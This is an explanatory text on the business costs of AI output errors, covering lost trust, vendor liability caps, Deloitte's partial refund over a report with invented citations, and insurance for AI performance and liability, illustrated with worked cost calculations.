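The cost of lost trust can be estimated, despite the common objection that trust is an attitude and has no price. The formula needs only the spending that follows from the attitude, and much of that appears in a firm's records. An experiment can also put a price on the attitude itself, as the falling bids for the diagram tool show. Leaving lost trust out of a business case treats its cost as zero.

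A firm can estimate the extra checking caused by lost trust if it logs which outputs staff check and measures the error rate on a random sample. If staff checked 10% of outputs before a publicised error and 60% after it, while the error rate stayed at 1%, the extra checks would cost $37,400 a year, half the $74,800 cost of checking every output.

A firm can use usage logs to estimate what it loses when employees abandon the AI. If employees quietly go back to doing 500 suitable tasks a year by hand, the firm loses $69 on each, or $34,500 a year. Someone has to check which tasks they took back, because employees who do by hand only the tasks that the AI gets wrong are saving the firm money.

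Customer records give only a rough range for the cost of lost trust. Suppose that 10% of customers leave in a normal year, and that 7 of the 50 who experienced a reversal leave. The apparent effect is four percentage points, but with so few customers the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. At $4,000 per customer, lost business costs at most about $640 per reversal. That loss would have to reach $1,870 to make checking worthwhile at a 1% error rate, so the firm can decide whether to check without knowing the exact figure.

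That comparison leaves out people who heard about the error and never became customers. A law firm cannot count the prospective clients who read about a court sanction and hired someone else.

Share prices are too noisy to measure this wider loss of standing in most cases. A $20 billion company whose shares typically move by 1.5% a day gains or loses $300 million on an ordinary day, which would hide a $100 million loss caused by damaged trust. Large falls are also hard to interpret. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, when news spread of a factual error in an advertisement for its Bard chatbot. But Microsoft had announced a rival product the day before, and Google gave a disappointing presentation on the same day. The shares recovered within months.

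A firm can still work out how likely a scandal would have to be to change its decision. In the example, unchecked AI saves $690,000 a year compared with employees. If a scandal would cost $7 million in lost business, the AI would cancel that saving by raising the yearly chance of a scandal about ten percentage points above the chance with employees.

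## Who pays: contracts, refunds and insurance

A firm that fears a $7 million scandal can try to shift the loss to someone else. Several parties may be involved in one AI error: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that built a product on it, the firm that used the product, the professional who signed the work and the client who relied on it. Who bears the loss depends on the contracts between them and on what each has insured.

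### What vendors promise

Developers promise little about accuracy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other developers offer comparable terms, usually with no warranty of performance. A customer may therefore have no claim over an ordinary wrong answer, and the cap limits any claim it does have.

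In the worked example, an office pays $1 per output, or $10,000 a year for 10,000 outputs. If 1% are wrong and nobody checks them, the errors cost $100,000 a year. With liability capped at a year's fees, the vendor would owe at most a tenth of that, even if it accepted responsibility for every error. If one shared error spoils all 10,000 outputs in a year, the loss is at least $10 million and the cap covers at most 0.1% of it.

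The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google give customers an indemnity, a promise to bear the cost if someone sues over infringement. It doesn't cover errors such as a clinic's wrong billing code or a law firm's invented case.

The loss from an AI error usually stays with the firm that used the system. Chubb warns that claimants may hold a firm responsible because it authorised the AI and relied on it, even if the vendor's product failed. Bargaining offers limited help. CSIS reports that large companies told researchers they accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because there are only a handful of developers to buy from.

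Developers have a reasonable case for not paying for every loss. They cannot yet price their own legal risks, let alone their customers'. They also don't know whether an answer will end up in an internal memo or a court filing, and the customer decides whether anyone checks it. If developers paid for every loss, customers would have a reason to stop checking.

### Paying only for successful results

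Some economists expect vendors to accept more of the risk. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes a shift from selling software to selling outcomes, in which investors value firms for their ability to absorb risk. According to Murray, Catalini calls this "liability as a service". Rune Kvist, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), told Fortune (2025) that vendors of AI agents promise to do the work itself, which makes their potential liability much bigger.

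A vendor that is paid by result may still have no liability for errors. If it charges $1 for each accepted output and nothing for rejected ones, the office in the example saves at most $100 a year in fees on the 100 outputs that cost it $100,000. The vendor is also paid for errors that nobody notices, because those outputs count as successes.

A vendor that took on the whole loss would have to charge at least A + e·q·L, which is $11 per output at a 1% error rate and $51 at 5%. Buyers could then use prices to compare vendors' error rates, which they cannot do when every vendor charges about $1 and excludes liability.

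In Bauer's model, a provider whose staff are good at catching AI errors can afford to promise more compensation, so clients can treat a high liability cap as a sign of quality that they cannot see in the finished work. If a client can prove only half of a provider's errors, as Bauer assumes for legal research, agreed damages must be twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. Bauer assumes that English courts would enforce about three times the loss (plausible range 1.2 to 4) but that American courts would enforce no more than the loss itself. An American provider would therefore do better to keep logs and agree on clear acceptance criteria, which make errors easier to prove. The model is theoretical, and the multiples are rough readings of case law.

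### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The report, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

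The department had agreed that Deloitte could use an AI tool to analyse the system's code, but the errors came from minor work at the end of the project. Deloitte (2025) told the Finance Department in a letter that staff had used AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case. Reviewers corrected some of the errors and missed others. Deloitte investigated after a newspaper asked about four of the sources, then found more errors when it reviewed the whole report.

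According to the letter, staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with company policy. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which cites evidence the Finance Department gave to a Senate hearing. That is 22% of the contract, and neither side seems to have explained how they arrived at it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said the substance of the review still stood. It published a corrected report in October 2025 and had to replace that one in February 2026, as its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page notes.

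If AI saved Deloitte 20 hours on the citations, at A$200 an hour, it saved A$4,000. The refund was 24 times that, so one such refund in every 24 reports would cancel the savings, before counting lost business or time spent on corrections. Looking up the references would have taken a few hours and cost much less than the refund.

The client's staff had to deal with the errors, the press and the Senate, and the refund may not have covered their time. Deloitte's letters carry a notice that a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability. Such schemes cap the damages clients can win in court, so a client may face a cap much like the one the firm faces with its own AI vendor.

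### Insurance for AI errors

An institution that cannot pass a loss to its vendor may be able to insure against it. Performance cover pays when a model performs below an agreed level, while liability cover pays when someone makes a claim against the policyholder.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance for AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy target for a particular use, and the policy pays if the model misses it. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody has to be legally liable for the loss for the policy to pay. A vendor can use the policy to back a guarantee to its customers, and a firm can use it to cover its own losses from a model it built or bought.

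Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, offers cover for AI mistakes with Munich Re, up to €15 million. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of targets for a model, such as catching 95% of manufacturing defects or 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic asks for records comparing the model's past predictions with what happened.

Armilla sells liability cover on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. Its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists as covered the losses to third parties from inaccurate outputs and from the mistakes of AI agents. In one of its illustrations, an AI purchasing agent falls below an agreed level of order accuracy and orders from the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' extra costs.

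AIUC tests an AI system against its own standard before offering insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company to hold such a policy after going through 5,835 technical tests. The policy can cover cases where an agent gives a customer incorrect information.

| Insurer | What triggers payment | Published limit | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re and Mosaic | The model misses an agreed accuracy target | €15 million | The model's past performance and stability |
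| Armilla | A third party claims for a loss the AI caused | $25 million per customer, $5 million per model | A technical review of each system |
| AIUC | A loss caused by an AI agent that passed its tests | $50 million per customer | Test results |

None of these insurers seems to publish its prices.

Performance cover protects the office if a model gets worse, but it does not pay for expected errors. Suppose the office in the example insures against an error rate above 2%. At its usual rate of 1%, it still pays the whole $100,000. If a model upgrade raises the rate to 5% and the policy covers the errors above the limit, the insurer pays $300,000 and the office pays $200,000.

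Replacing people with AI can also remove insurance that an institution already had. Munich Re describes a bank that wants to replace its property valuers with AI models. Professional indemnity insurance had protected the bank against overvaluation, and the bank worries about that risk under the new system. A fair comparison of the valuers and the models would include the cost of replacing the lost cover.

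### Exclusions and malpractice cover

Larger insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed for permission to exclude it, CSIS reports, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI played a part. Some insurers may not use the exclusions they file for, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

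The standard AI exclusion that took effect in January 2026 has a limited effect on office work because it applies to general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A wrong billing code or a missed deadline usually causes a purely financial loss, which falls under professional liability insurance (also called errors and omissions). The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* describes some insurers refusing to cover AI outputs under these policies too, while others add explicit cover for a list of AI risks. The broadest exclusions are appearing in policies for directors and for employment disputes. One AI mistake may lead to claims under several policies, each of which excludes a different part of the loss.

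*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC with insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither include nor exclude AI risk (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells insurance that explicitly covers AI, so it benefits from this finding. Two insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, consider worries about such policies exaggerated because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

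Malpractice insurance covers lawyers and doctors when clients or patients claim for negligent work, and the professional who signs an AI draft is responsible for it. If a client lost a case because of a misread legal authority, the lawyer's policy would probably pay unless it had Berkley's AI exclusion. Malpractice insurance generally does not pay court sanctions, so the lawyer or firm has to pay them. It also generally does not cover a hospital that has to repay an auditor, because no patient has made a claim.

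In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, Brady (2026) found no public medical malpractice cases involving AI scribes, though Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Most malpractice claims settle privately, and patients can take years to discover that a note was wrong.

### How a premium is built

An insurer starts with the losses it expects to pay, then adds its expenses, its profit and a margin for bad years. If claims take up 60% of premiums, the premium is the expected loss divided by 0.6. For the office with 10,000 unchecked outputs and a 1% error rate, that is

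$100,000 / 0.6 = about $167,000

so insurance adds about $67,000 a year to the cost of errors. An uncaught error now costs the office $1,667 in premium instead of $1,000 in losses, provided the premium follows the error rate. That changes the break-even rates.

| | Uninsured | Insured |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchecked | below 2% | below 1.2% |
| Check | 2% to 26% | 1.2% to 20% |
| Give to an employee | above 26% | above 20% |

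An accurately priced policy therefore makes checking worthwhile at lower error rates. The insured column assumes that the office also insures checked work and employees' work on the same terms.

Insurance is poor value for scattered errors. About 50 reversals a year at $2,000 each cost $100,000, give or take $14,000. The office would pay an extra $67,000 to avoid a variation it could easily absorb. Munich Re describes its AI cover as suited to frequent, small losses, but an institution with steady errors is usually better off budgeting for them itself.

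Insurance makes more sense for the rare year when a shared error spoils everything. Armilla's limit of $5 million per model would cover a quarter to half of that year's $10 million to $20 million loss.

### Less care once insured

A policyholder who no longer bears the loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem insurers call *moral hazard*. Suppose the office's error rate is 5% and it checks everything. One output in a hundred still goes out wrong, the expected loss is $100,000 and the premium is $167,000. Once insured, the office could stop checking and save $150,000 on checking and $24,000 on rework, but the insurer's expected losses would rise to $500,000, three times the premium.

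Insurers usually respond by making the policyholder bear part of each loss. In this example, a check is worth its cost to the office only if the office pays at least 44% of each loss, which means a deductible of about $870 on a $2,000 reversal.

Insurers can also make safeguards a condition of cover. AIUC requires certification and has outside evaluators test systems every quarter. Experience with cyber insurance suggests that such conditions work only if somebody checks them. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve recalls applicants who told insurers they used a second login step, but half the time had not set it up properly. Insurers started verifying the answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

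### Why prices are hard to set

Unlike the insurer in the example, real insurers don't know the error rate, the chance of reversal or the loss with much confidence. A false statement by an AI system cost Air Canada C$812, while another company faces a claim for $110 million over AI summaries, according to CSIS. With so few cases and such a wide range, insurers can learn very little from the average.

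Each new model version also makes past losses a less reliable guide to future ones. The actuary Li adds that AI agents leave sparse records and may behave differently when given the same task twice, so it can be hard to work out what caused a loss.

Correlated errors make insurance more expensive even when the average loss is known. Suppose an insurer covers 100 offices, each with a 2% chance of losing $10 million in any year. Expected losses are $20 million a year and premiums, with losses again at 60% of premiums, are $33 million. If the offices use unrelated models, about two will have a loss in a typical year, and it is very unlikely that more than six will. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of fifty, which is thirty times its annual premiums. This helps explain why insurers offer such low coverage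 limits.

One way insurers deal with the lack of claims data is to test the AI model themselves. Armilla's founder, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters (2025) that the company can examine a model and estimate its probability of failing. Proeve reports that Armilla has evaluated more than 500 systems, but argues that nobody has publicly shown how a test score translates into losses. The insurer running the test also isn't independent, although it will lose money on claims if it tests too leniently.

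### Whether prices reflect error rates

The price of most policies does not depend on how reliable the AI's output is. Proeve writes that insurers usually price professional cover for technology companies on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, as they would for a payroll program. The insurance provider Vouch lists similar factors. Testudo, a newer company that covers lawsuits over generative AI, can quote a price within an hour based on the model's supplier, its use and the customer's business, its chief executive told Ross (2026). Those factors are more closely related to reliability, but they cannot reflect whether the customer checks the AI's outputs.

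Two firms of the same size may pay much the same insurance premium even if one has an error rate of 1% and the other 5%, a fivefold difference in expected losses. The careful firm then subsidises the careless one, which has no financial reason to check more.

Performance cover comes closest to putting a price on errors, because the insurer looks at how often the model was right. It works best where the correct answer soon becomes known, as when a house sells or a customer reports a fraud. It would work badly for refused insurance claims, because most people don't appeal them.

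An institution can find out whether its insurer takes errors into account by asking for quotes with and without checks on the AI output. In the example, with a 5% error rate, dropping the checks should raise the premium from $167,000 to $833,000. If the two quotes are almost the same, the insurer is not pricing the errors.
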